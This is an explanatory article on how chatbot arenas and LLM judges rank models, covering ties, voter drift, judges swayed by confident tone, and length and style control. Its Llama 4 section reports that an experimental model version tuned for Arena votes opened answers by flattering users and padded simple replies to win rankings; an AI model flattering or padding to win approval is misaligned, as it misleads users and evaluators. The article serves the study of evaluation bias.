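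Draws were also hardly more common between closely rated models than between models further apart. They were slightly rarer, by 4% to 11%, only in the 10% of battles with the largest rating gaps. The question mattered more than the rating gap. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. The easiest questions were 1.37 times as likely to end in a draw, and the most objective ones 1.35 times. If 35% of battles normally end in a draw, about 48% of battles on the easiest questions would. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will probably both answer "Paris", and the voter has little reason to prefer either.

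Most ratings between the extremes made no clear difference, so these two features of a question explain only some of the draws. The analysis also doesn't separate ordinary ties from rejections, which probably have different causes, since both answers can be good enough when a question is easy and are more likely to both fail when it is hard. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's data, voters rejected both answers to 14.7% of the easy English questions, compared with 17.2% of English questions overall.

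Ties can still help a rating method that treats them as a separate kind of result. Bakshi and colleagues corrected for closely related models and found that their method predicted new votes better, mostly because it also modelled ties.

### An imaginary bad model

Researchers who work on Arena have designed a rating model that makes use of rejections. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, add an imaginary "bad" model with a fixed strength of 1. If the two real models have strengths φ_A and φ_B, then

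P(A wins) = φ_A / (φ_A + λφ_B + 1)

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + φ_A + φ_B)

B's chance of winning has the same form as A's, and ties make up the remainder. The number λ is at least 1, and a higher value makes ties more common. With λ = 1.25, two evenly matched pairs would look like this:

| Strength of each model | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 9% | 11% |
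| 1 | 31% | 31% | 5% | 33% |

Bradley–Terry would give the two models in each pair equal strengths. Here the rejections show that the first pair is better. They also supply the missing zero point, because the imaginary model's strength is always 1. The full method estimates strengths separately for each question, so it can also identify the questions on which models tend to fail.

Frick and colleagues conclude that a model's strength then reflects its absolute quality, but this is true only relative to the voters' standard at the time. If voters become pickier and reject the second pair 40% of the time instead of 33%, each model's estimated strength falls from 1 to 0.75. Both models would lose 50 points on the Elo scale even though neither had changed.

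### Correcting the drift with unchanged pairs

If the drift affects all models alike, researchers can use unchanged models to measure and remove it. Suppose voters reject an unchanged reference pair 15% of the time in January and 21% in June. Over the same months, rejections involving another model rise from 12% to 19%. Drift accounts for six of those seven points, and the remaining point may have to do with the model itself. The method resembles the use of anchor scripts in schools, except that nobody has agreed on the quality of the reference pair.

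Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from the verdicts on pairs that did. Before the correction, rejections had risen significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Someone looking only at the raw figures might have concluded that those 17 models had become worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, with a significant rise for three models and a significant fall for one.

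The correction removes anything that affects all pairs in the same way, including questions that get harder for every model. To isolate the change in voters, Arena would have to show people the same saved questions and answers repeatedly, which Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest as a stricter test. The reference models also have to stay in use, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows it to retire a model from battles when, for example, a newer one in the same series exists. Very old references would eventually stop being useful even if they stayed, because once voters reject a pair nearly every time, the figure can't rise much further.

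Some of the drift may also be worth keeping. If people now rely on AI for more demanding work, an answer that was good enough in 2023 may no longer meet their needs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore recommend publishing the raw rejection rate alongside the corrected one. On the fourteen pairs with votes from both years, the rates were 23.3% by the later standard and 15.5% by the earlier one. The correction can convert one rate into the other, but which standard is right depends on what people need the answer for. A threshold that suits film recommendations may be far too low for advice about a loan contract.

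Chen, Zheng and Zhu also propose asking voters two separate questions in every comparison: which answer is better, and whether the answers are acceptable. The man with the two letters could then choose the second letter and still reject both. The ranking would count his choice instead of treating his rejection as a tie.

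## The same judge asked to compare and to score

Arena's voters choose whether to compare two answers or reject both, so researchers can't tell from their votes how the question a judge is asked affects the verdict. To find out, they have to show the same judge the same answers and change only the question. Most of the recent experiments use LLM judges because people remember the first round, while a language model starts afresh with every request.

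### A wrong answer in a more confident tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four LLM judges compare pairs of answers to MT-bench questions and also score each answer on its own from 1 to 7. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer in each pair and asked the judges again. The rewriting model could change the tone but not the facts, and it could not correct any mistakes.

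In one question, half the passengers on a bus get off at the first stop and 4 people get on. At the second stop, 6 get off and 8 get on, leaving 25. The task is to find how many people boarded at the terminal. The right answer is 38 (38/2 + 4 − 6 + 8 = 25), but one model had answered 15. The assertive version of its answer begins, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." A flattering version includes thanks to the user for the interesting problem, and a wordy one refers to a "meticulous examination" of the conditions, but both also give 15.

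After rewrites like these, the judges changed their preference in about 35% of comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when the preference came from separate scores. Tripathi and colleagues call this problem distracted evaluation, in which a judge with a clear criterion changes its verdict because of something irrelevant to that criterion.

When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores.

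### Judges that avoid ties

Tripathi and colleagues also tested the judges on answers that were equally good by design. Each question came with three formatting instructions, and the judge had to assess only how well an answer followed them. For example, a question about the Arctic climate required bullet points, more than five capitalised words, and no "yes" or "no". The original answer and its assertive version, which warned that the Arctic "is no place for the faint of heart", both met all three requirements, so the correct verdict was a tie.

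| Judge | Changed preference, comparing | Changed preference, scoring | Ties between equal answers, comparing | Ties between equal answers, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The comparing judges could declare a tie but hardly ever did. They were also instructed to be objective and to ignore length, but this evidently didn't help much.

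Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found something similar in a small study of two OpenAI models as judges. The study used 29 questions with two good answers each and ran every comparison and scoring request 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still usually picked a winner, although on average 13.6% of the repeated verdicts went against the majority for that question. The verdict never changed on about a third of the questions and split almost evenly on a few, a difference that running each comparison once would not reveal.

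### How much the coarse scale explains

Scoring on a scale from 1 to 7 can hide a change that a comparison would show. Suppose a judge values the winning answer at 5.3 and the losing one at 5.1, and rewriting the loser in a more confident tone adds 0.3 to its value. The loser now wins the comparison by 5.4 to 5.3. In whole-number scores, both answers get a 5 before and after the rewrite, even though the tone affects the judge equally in both formats.

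A change of tone that adds one point or less to an answer's score can never reverse the order of two whole-number scores. It raises the rounded score by at most 1, and the losing answer started at least 1 behind, so that answer can tie but not win. Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score as an average of the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the judge's probability for each, which gives values such as 5.37. Two such values would almost never be identical, so tie rates of 85% to 93% imply that the team rounded the scores at least for that test. If they also rounded them when counting changed preferences, rounding may explain a good part of the gap between 35% and 9%.

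Some of the 35% may also have little to do with tone. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite of the losing answer, so we can't tell from it how often any change of wording would change a close decision. The assertive, wordy and flattering versions changed 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of comparisons. The similarity of these figures across such different styles suggests that rewriting alone may have had some effect, especially since many of the original answers came from weak early models.

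Another of their tests is harder to explain away. The judges had to tell an answer that followed all three formatting instructions from one that broke one, two or three of them. A tie counted as a failure, so a coarse scale could only lower the scoring judges' accuracy. Without any restyling, judges usually identified the better answer whether they were comparing or scoring. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound more assertive, the comparing judges' accuracy fell sharply, particularly if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the scoring judges' accuracy stayed about the same.

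### The comparative trap

In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), Jeong, Park and colleagues had already found the same weakness, along with a strength. They tested LLM judges on two sets of answers with known human preferences. The ordinary set came from MT-bench. The adversarial set, LLMBar, has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks impressive. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference.

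| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scoring | Adversarial pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Scoring did better on the adversarial pairs, and comparing did better on the ordinary ones. The scores on the adversarial pairs were fractional, again calculated from the judge's probabilities, so rounding can't explain why scoring did better there. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than a coin toss when comparing these pairs, so the impressive but wrong answers misled it.

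On the ordinary pairs, the scores were whole numbers and often tied, and ties counted against scoring whenever people had a preference. Jeong and colleagues therefore also tried fractional scores on 358 other ordinary pairs, where no ties were allowed. Comparing still did better, but for GPT-4o the margin was under 4 points (93.9% to 90.2%), compared with 17 on the first set. The two sets contain different pairs, so this doesn't isolate the effect of ties, but ties probably account for much of the larger gap.

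In one adversarial pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first answer lists about a dozen applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. The second describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its route. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them and chose the first for its breadth, although the user had asked for one example.

The judges often identified such flaws in an answer but chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the chosen answer. In their remedy, PRePair, the judge analyses each answer without seeing the other, then receives both analyses and chooses. With this method, GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the list as going beyond the request, and it chose the vacuum cleaner instead.

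PRePair raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%. Asking for two separate analyses while both answers were in view raised it only to 37.6%, so most of the benefit came from hiding the other answer. With PRePair, GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly out of 319. On the ordinary pairs, the method made little difference to the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and lowered the accuracy of the other two judges by about 3 points each.

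### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can have a model write several answers to the same question and show the user only the one a judge picks. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well GPT-5 makes this choice on questions from Chatbot Arena. Reference scores released with the answers served as the standard of quality.

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers often got the same score. Landesberg then showed it 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which was better, allowing ties.

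| | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when the judge named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct overall, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row shows how much of the possible gain over a random pick each judge achieves. Suppose four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick is worth 0.74 on average, and a perfect pick is worth 0.90. A judge that achieves 21% of the possible gain picks answers worth about 0.78 on average.

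GPT-5 could detect differences between many of the answers it scored as ties. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared the answers in those pairs, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for the smallest gaps to 94.1% for the largest.

Breaking ties in some other way doesn't help as much. In a separate test on 500 questions, averaging five scores for each answer cut the share of questions with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

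The advantage of comparing also disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per question, where comparing every pair takes six judgements and scoring takes four. On 40 questions, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% of the possible gain by scoring and 68.6% by comparing, and comparing used about twice as much text. On 100 questions, GPT-4.1 mini achieved 26.2% by scoring and 12.3% by comparing. A larger analysis of 3,741 questions favoured comparing, but almost none of those questions had all six comparisons. The samples in the stricter test are small, and GPT-5's scores did far better on them than in the main test, so the results seem to depend heavily on the questions and the reference used.

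Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only a proxy for quality. If a confident tone raises those scores, the test would count a verdict swayed by tone as correct. The gain from 60.5% to 80.6% therefore shows that comparing agrees much better with the reference scores. This is weaker evidence than Tripathi and colleagues' formatting checks.

### Newer judges

The four judges in the study by Tripathi and colleagues were open models from 2024. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has since done poorly in a test by Landesberg, in which five models scored answers to the same 500 questions. It came last with 18.6% of the possible gain, while GPT-5.2 came first with 69.4%. GPT-5.2 achieved more by scoring alone than GPT-5 did by comparing in the main test, though GPT-5.2 had different questions and more answers to choose from.

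Scoring's advantage on adversarial pairs also shrank as the judges improved, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points for GPT-4o, or six pairs out of 319. But a larger model isn't always harder to distract. Llama 3.3 70B changed its preference more often than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, though the larger of the two Qwen models did slightly better than the smaller one.

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that it still matters whether a judge scores outputs or compares them. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to rank different configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering. Scoring and comparing produced the same broad tiers but a different order within them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that the choice between scoring and comparing affected reliability more than the number of judges did. It puts the maximum reliability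 at 0.62 for scoring with generic instructions, 0.80 for scoring with MT-bench's own instructions, and 0.95 to 0.97 for comparing.

But judges that all favor a confident tone will also agree with one another. The comparing judges in that study gave the first answer an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, which is also a consistent error. The 35% figure probably overstates how easily a current judge's verdict changes, but none of these studies repeated the rewriting experiment on GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, and both models are now about a year old.

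### Two dictionaries

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a comparison picks up small differences of any kind. In Landesberg's test, the reference scores of similar answers tied only 16% of the time, so there was usually a difference in quality to find, and naming a winner helped. In the formatting test, the answers did not differ in quality, so the comparison could pick up only a difference in tone.

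A judge can score two answers correctly but pick the worse one when comparing them. Sensitivity alone doesn't explain this, so comparing must also change how much each feature counts. Psychologists have studied this shift in people since the 1990s.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Some saw both dictionaries and others saw only one.

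| Dictionary | Average price, seen together | Average price, seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |

Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. When they see the two dictionaries together, they learn that one has twice as many entries as the other. Hsee concluded that comparison gives more weight to features that are hard to judge alone and less to those that are easy. The price difference between dictionaries seen alone could be due to chance, but the reversal as a whole was clearly significant.

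People can also judge a difficult feature without a comparison if they know its range. Hsee asked other students about two CD players. One held more discs, and the other had less distortion (0.003% instead of 0.01%). Students who saw only one player offered more for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212), while students who saw both offered more for the one with better sound. When Hsee told students that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, both groups offered more for the one with better sound.

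Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, then directly tested how a known range affects scores. They showed each of 294 students just one university applicant's result on an unfamiliar exam and asked them to rate the applicant from 0 to 10.

| Exam result | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating without the range | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
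| Average rating with the range (1,100 to 1,400) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Without the range, the worst and best possible applicants got nearly the same rating. GPT-5 may give many tied scores for a similar reason, since it has to score each answer without seeing what better and worse ones look like. Professional translators may avoid this problem by using error definitions.

Hsee's idea would also explain the distracted judges, if it applies to language models. A judge can check one answer for bullet points and capital letters without seeing another. Judging how confident an answer about the Arctic ought to sound is much harder, but a judge who sees two versions can easily tell that the assertive one sounds more confident than the plainer one. Comparing would then shift weight from the instructions to tone, just as it shifted weight from the dictionaries' covers to their entries.

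Comparing can also have the opposite effect when style is easy to judge and substance is hard. In the Dr. Fox experiments, students rated slick lecturers who said little above duller ones who covered the material in depth. The education researcher Herbert Marsh predicted in 1984 that students who compared two lectures would notice the content more. That remains a prediction, and it depends on students recognising which lecture contains more. Each dictionary's description gave the number of entries, but two letters about lending money to a brother include no such measure of how sound their advice is. A reader who can't judge the advice in one letter may not be able to judge it by comparing two.

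Hsee and colleagues think that comparing usually leads to better decisions. In their clearest example, from Hsee (1998), people valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one, but only when they saw just one of the servings. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a conference on improving psychological research, reports a replication with 403 participants. The replication confirmed that people who see only one option can value the lesser one more, but gave weaker support for the finding that people who see both prefer the greater one.

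A comparison can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter afterwards. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a shopper who compares two loudspeakers and buys the uglier one because it sounds slightly better. At home, without the other speaker, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but still has to look at the ugly speaker. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two experiments on this effect in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. People who considered several outcomes together overestimated how much happier an author would be to sell 160 books than 80. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed. People who use a chatbot normally see one answer, like the shopper at home, so a small difference that decides a vote on Arena may not matter to them.

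Scoring doesn't reliably protect people from a confident tone, though. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were and asked people to judge them. People preferred the more assertive answers, and the tone also distorted how they marked errors, which is an absolute task. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators, or several annotators with their judgements carefully combined. Training would help with the bus question if it made people do the sum. Someone who skips the sum has little reason to doubt the claim that 15 passengers boarded, whether they see it alone or beside another answer.

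## Length and formatting: adjusting the votes

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download, and advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 points on Arena. That put it second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just under Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But the experimental version wasn't available to download, and when Arena tested the version that was, it came 32nd.

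### The two versions of Llama 4

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). An irritated commentator quoted on the blog thezvi wrote that nearly every answer began by praising the user, with lines like "That's a very insightful question!", and that simple questions often got replies of 1,000 words or more.

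In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena complained that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports Meta's reply that it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat. Heise adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had also tested many private variants before the release, so selecting among them may have added a few points.

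Arena already offered a second ranking, adjusted for length and formatting, in which the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. Its score fell by 110 points to 1307, so the other leading models must have lost points too, or it would have dropped much further. Fifth is still far above the other version's 32nd place, so the features that Arena measured seem to explain only part of the difference between the two versions. Flattery and emojis, which the adjustment ignored, may explain some of the rest, and the experimental version may also have given better answers. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models were often only marginally apart, so the ranks make the gap look larger than it was.

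### Short and long answers from one model

The adjustment comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and three colleagues showed that length could easily sway the results. They asked the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, for concise answers and then for verbose ones, and entered both sets in the test.

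| Answers from GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Normal | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Verbose | 64.3% | 51.6% |

One line of instructions could raise a system's win rate by 14 points. To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the chance of winning depends on which system answered, how much longer its answer was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

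The corrected test is clearly harder to game, but it may not be more valid, because the experiment changed the content of the answers along with their length. A concise answer may leave out something the user needed, in which case it should lose more often. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard, since its voters may favour long answers.

### Style control on Arena

In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) brought the method to human votes. Users had been asking why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the calculation. They count four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), its headers, its lists and its pieces of bold text. For each feature f, they compare answers A and B with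 the formula

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1020 = 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60 = 0.33. The next step is to standardise these values, so that a value of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation across all battles. The Bradley–Terry formula then gets an extra term, like the one that Arena later added for the left-hand position:

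P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + s)/400))

Here d is again the rating gap, and s is the number of points A gains or loses because of its style. s is the sum of the four standardised differences, each multiplied by that feature's value in points. The fit estimates these values together with the ratings. The leaderboard shows only the ratings, which predict the vote between two answers of the same length and formatting.

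Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two models, L and S, and one feature, length. Both models write letters of advice, and voters compare their letters in 2,000 decisive votes. In half of these votes, L's letter has 600 tokens and S's has 200. In the other half, both letters have 200.

| | L wins | S wins | L's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| L's letter is three times as long | 600 | 400 | +70 |
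| Both letters are equally long | 480 | 520 | −14 |
| All votes | 1,080 | 920 | +28 |

The ordinary ranking puts L ahead by 28 points. The adjusted ranking puts S ahead by 14, which is the result when the letters are equally long. It attributes the other 84 points of L's lead in the first row to length. On Arena, length differences take every possible value, so the fit is the best compromise across all models.

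Li and colleagues found that a difference of one standard deviation in length was worth 43 points, while headers, lists and bold text were worth between 3 and 5 points each. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. In August 2025, however, Arena left it out of the default ranking for web search because style seemed to affect those votes differently. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues proposed a version that also adjusts for emojis and for how positive an answer sounds, which would cover more of what people disliked about Llama 4.

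### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French votes

The largest recent study of these effects uses votes from compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, say the site needs no account, avoids technical terms and is popular in schools and universities. Its voters are therefore probably less specialised than the hobbyists and researchers expected to use Chatbot Arena.

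In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations. For each pair of answers, they measured only what the models had written when the user voted. Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence length and vocabulary. Their main measure of vocabulary is the average share of distinct words across every run of 50 consecutive words in an answer. A run with 40 distinct words scores 0.8. Long answers repeat more words overall, but this measure hardly depends on length because every run is equally long.

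The table shows how much a model's odds of winning rose with a difference of one standard deviation in each formatting feature.

| Feature | Measured alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

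The last column covers the 127,092 votes for which all the measurements were available. Most of the figures shrink from left to right because answers with headers also tend to be longer and to have bold text and lists, so a feature measured alone also gets credit for the effects of the others. In the full analysis, length added 8.3% to the odds and varied vocabulary 16.8%, more than any formatting feature. These effects are modest. If two models are otherwise equal, 11.0% better odds mean winning 52.6% of the votes, a lead of 18 rating points, and 16.8% better odds mean winning 53.9%, a lead of 27.

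Length therefore seems to matter less than bold text here, the opposite of Arena's result in 2024. But the two studies don't standardise the differences in the same way, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The vocabulary result is also hard to interpret, because an answer full of precise technical terms would score well too.

Bold text was associated with winning in every subject that Zilinskas and colleagues examined, but less strongly in longer conversations. In the full analysis, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, and only 3.1% higher odds when they had asked more. People who continue a conversation may have different questions or be less satisfied with the first answers, so the extra reading may not explain the difference. In an analysis of formatting alone, roughly sorted into nine tasks, the effect of bold text was largest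 for requests for advice, at 38.9%.

Small effects on individual votes can still rearrange a crowded ranking. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The site's own leaderboard, which uses a different set of votes and adjusts for style by default, changed even more. On 27 July 2026, switching the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

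### Adjusted rankings and tests with answer keys

People may find a leaderboard more believable with GPT-5.3 in first place than in 47th because of what they already think of the model. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for outside evidence by comparing the rankings with tests that don't use votes. A correlation of 1 in the table below would mean that a ranking and a test put the models in the same order.

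| Test | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
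| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven tests. None of the drops is statistically clear, and seven drops are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests cover many of the same models. But the table does not support the idea that the adjustment brings a ranking closer to capability. Neither do the results from RSI Arena, an experiment in which AI agents trained chatbots and people then compared them. Across its ten models, progress on benchmarks correlated with voters' ratings at 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after it.

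The Epoch index, the broadest of the tests, doesn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether the largest changes in rank were right. The tests also cover mostly science, mathematics and programming, so an adjustment could better rank models by the soundness of their advice without bringing the ranking closer to their order in mathematics.

### Bias or part of quality

People who regard style as a bias can point to Llama 4. If a company can move up the ranking by telling its model to write more and use more bold text, the ranking rewards something that takes no effort and may waste the reader's time. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models, one accurate but terse and the other less accurate but prone to long, flowery answers. A single rating combines accuracy and style, but someone who wants correct code needs to know how accurate the model is.

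The opposing argument is that length and formatting often make an answer better. A longer letter about lending money may explain what to do if the brother stops paying, and bold text may help the reader find the one sentence that matters. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, highlighting and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they were learning. Learning from teaching materials is different from choosing between two answers, but the result suggests that formatting is more than decoration. If better models also tend to explain more and organise their answers better, style control takes away points they deserve.

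The votes fit both views. In the example with models L and S, L won 60% of the votes when its letter was three times as long. If the extra 400 tokens were compliments and repetition, and voters took length as a sign of effort, the adjustment is right to put S first. But if L wrote at length only when a request raised legal questions, and used the extra space to answer them, it won because it gave better advice, and the adjustment lowers its score for doing so. Both explanations produce the same table of wins, so another million votes would measure the 84 points more precisely without showing which explanation is right.

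Other patterns in the data are ambiguous in the same way. On compar:IA, the models that voters preferred also used more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. We'd expect this if formatting wins votes, and also if good models format well. Li and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, giving the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Arena has the same reservation about adjusting for tone, because a positive tone may go with better answers.

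Adjusting for correctness as well would help with reasoning questions, but letters of advice have no answer key to measure it against. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Readers can see from a large difference that a model's place depends on how they regard style, but not which ranking to believe.

### Testing style with the content held fixed

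An experiment could separate the effect of formatting from that of content. Software can remove the bold and header formatting from a letter without changing its words. Suppose an arena shows the plain version to a random half of voters and the formatted version to the other half, always beside the same competing letter. If the plain version wins 50% of the votes and the formatted version wins 53%, the formatting adds about 21 rating points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in a few hundred votes, so a reliable test would need roughly 4,400 votes for each version, which a large arena can collect without difficulty.

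Length is harder to test because a shorter letter usually says less. One solution is to add 400 tokens of repetition to one copy of a letter and 400 tokens of useful advice to another. Voters are rewarding length for its own sake if the padded copy beats the original, and content if only the copy with more advice does. Wu and Aji used a related design in *Style Over Substance*, asking people and language models to judge answers into which they had written deliberate flaws. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers for a similar purpose in their experiments on LLM judges.

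Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they looked forward to running randomised trials, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that if formatting mainly helps voters who have little else to judge by, removing it should change more votes after a single question than after a long conversation.

If bold text clearly wins votes when the words are unchanged, that still leaves open whether it misleads voters or helps them read. Asking people afterwards what the letter advised, and timing how long they took to find it, would help answer that.

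### The same adjustment with other voters

RSI Arena provides a check on how stable the adjustment is. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people at a conference and online compared the chatbots. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before people voted again. The organisers used Arena's method to estimate the value of each style feature separately for each round. The table converts their figures into Elo points per standard deviation, with 95% margins in brackets.

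| Feature | First round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) | 43 |
| List items | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) | 5 |
| Headers | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) | 4 |
| Bold text | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) | 3 |

The estimated effect of bold text fell from 39 points to zero in about two weeks, while the effect of length more than doubled. With so few votes, and features that tend to occur together, the fit can't reliably separate their effects. List items seem to have mattered more than they did on Arena in 2024, but a developer who took the first column as a reason to use bold text would have been mistaken.

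The combined adjustment gave more consistent results. NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same base model, led both raw rankings. After style control, it was nearly level with the chatbot that GPT-6 Astra had trained, at 1,094 points to 1,095 in the first round and 1,054 to 1,061 in the second. Yet in extra battles between the two at the end, people chose NVIDIA's 39 times and the other 18 times, with 8 votes for neither. Whether the two are equally good depends on whether NVIDIA's longer, more formatted answers were better.

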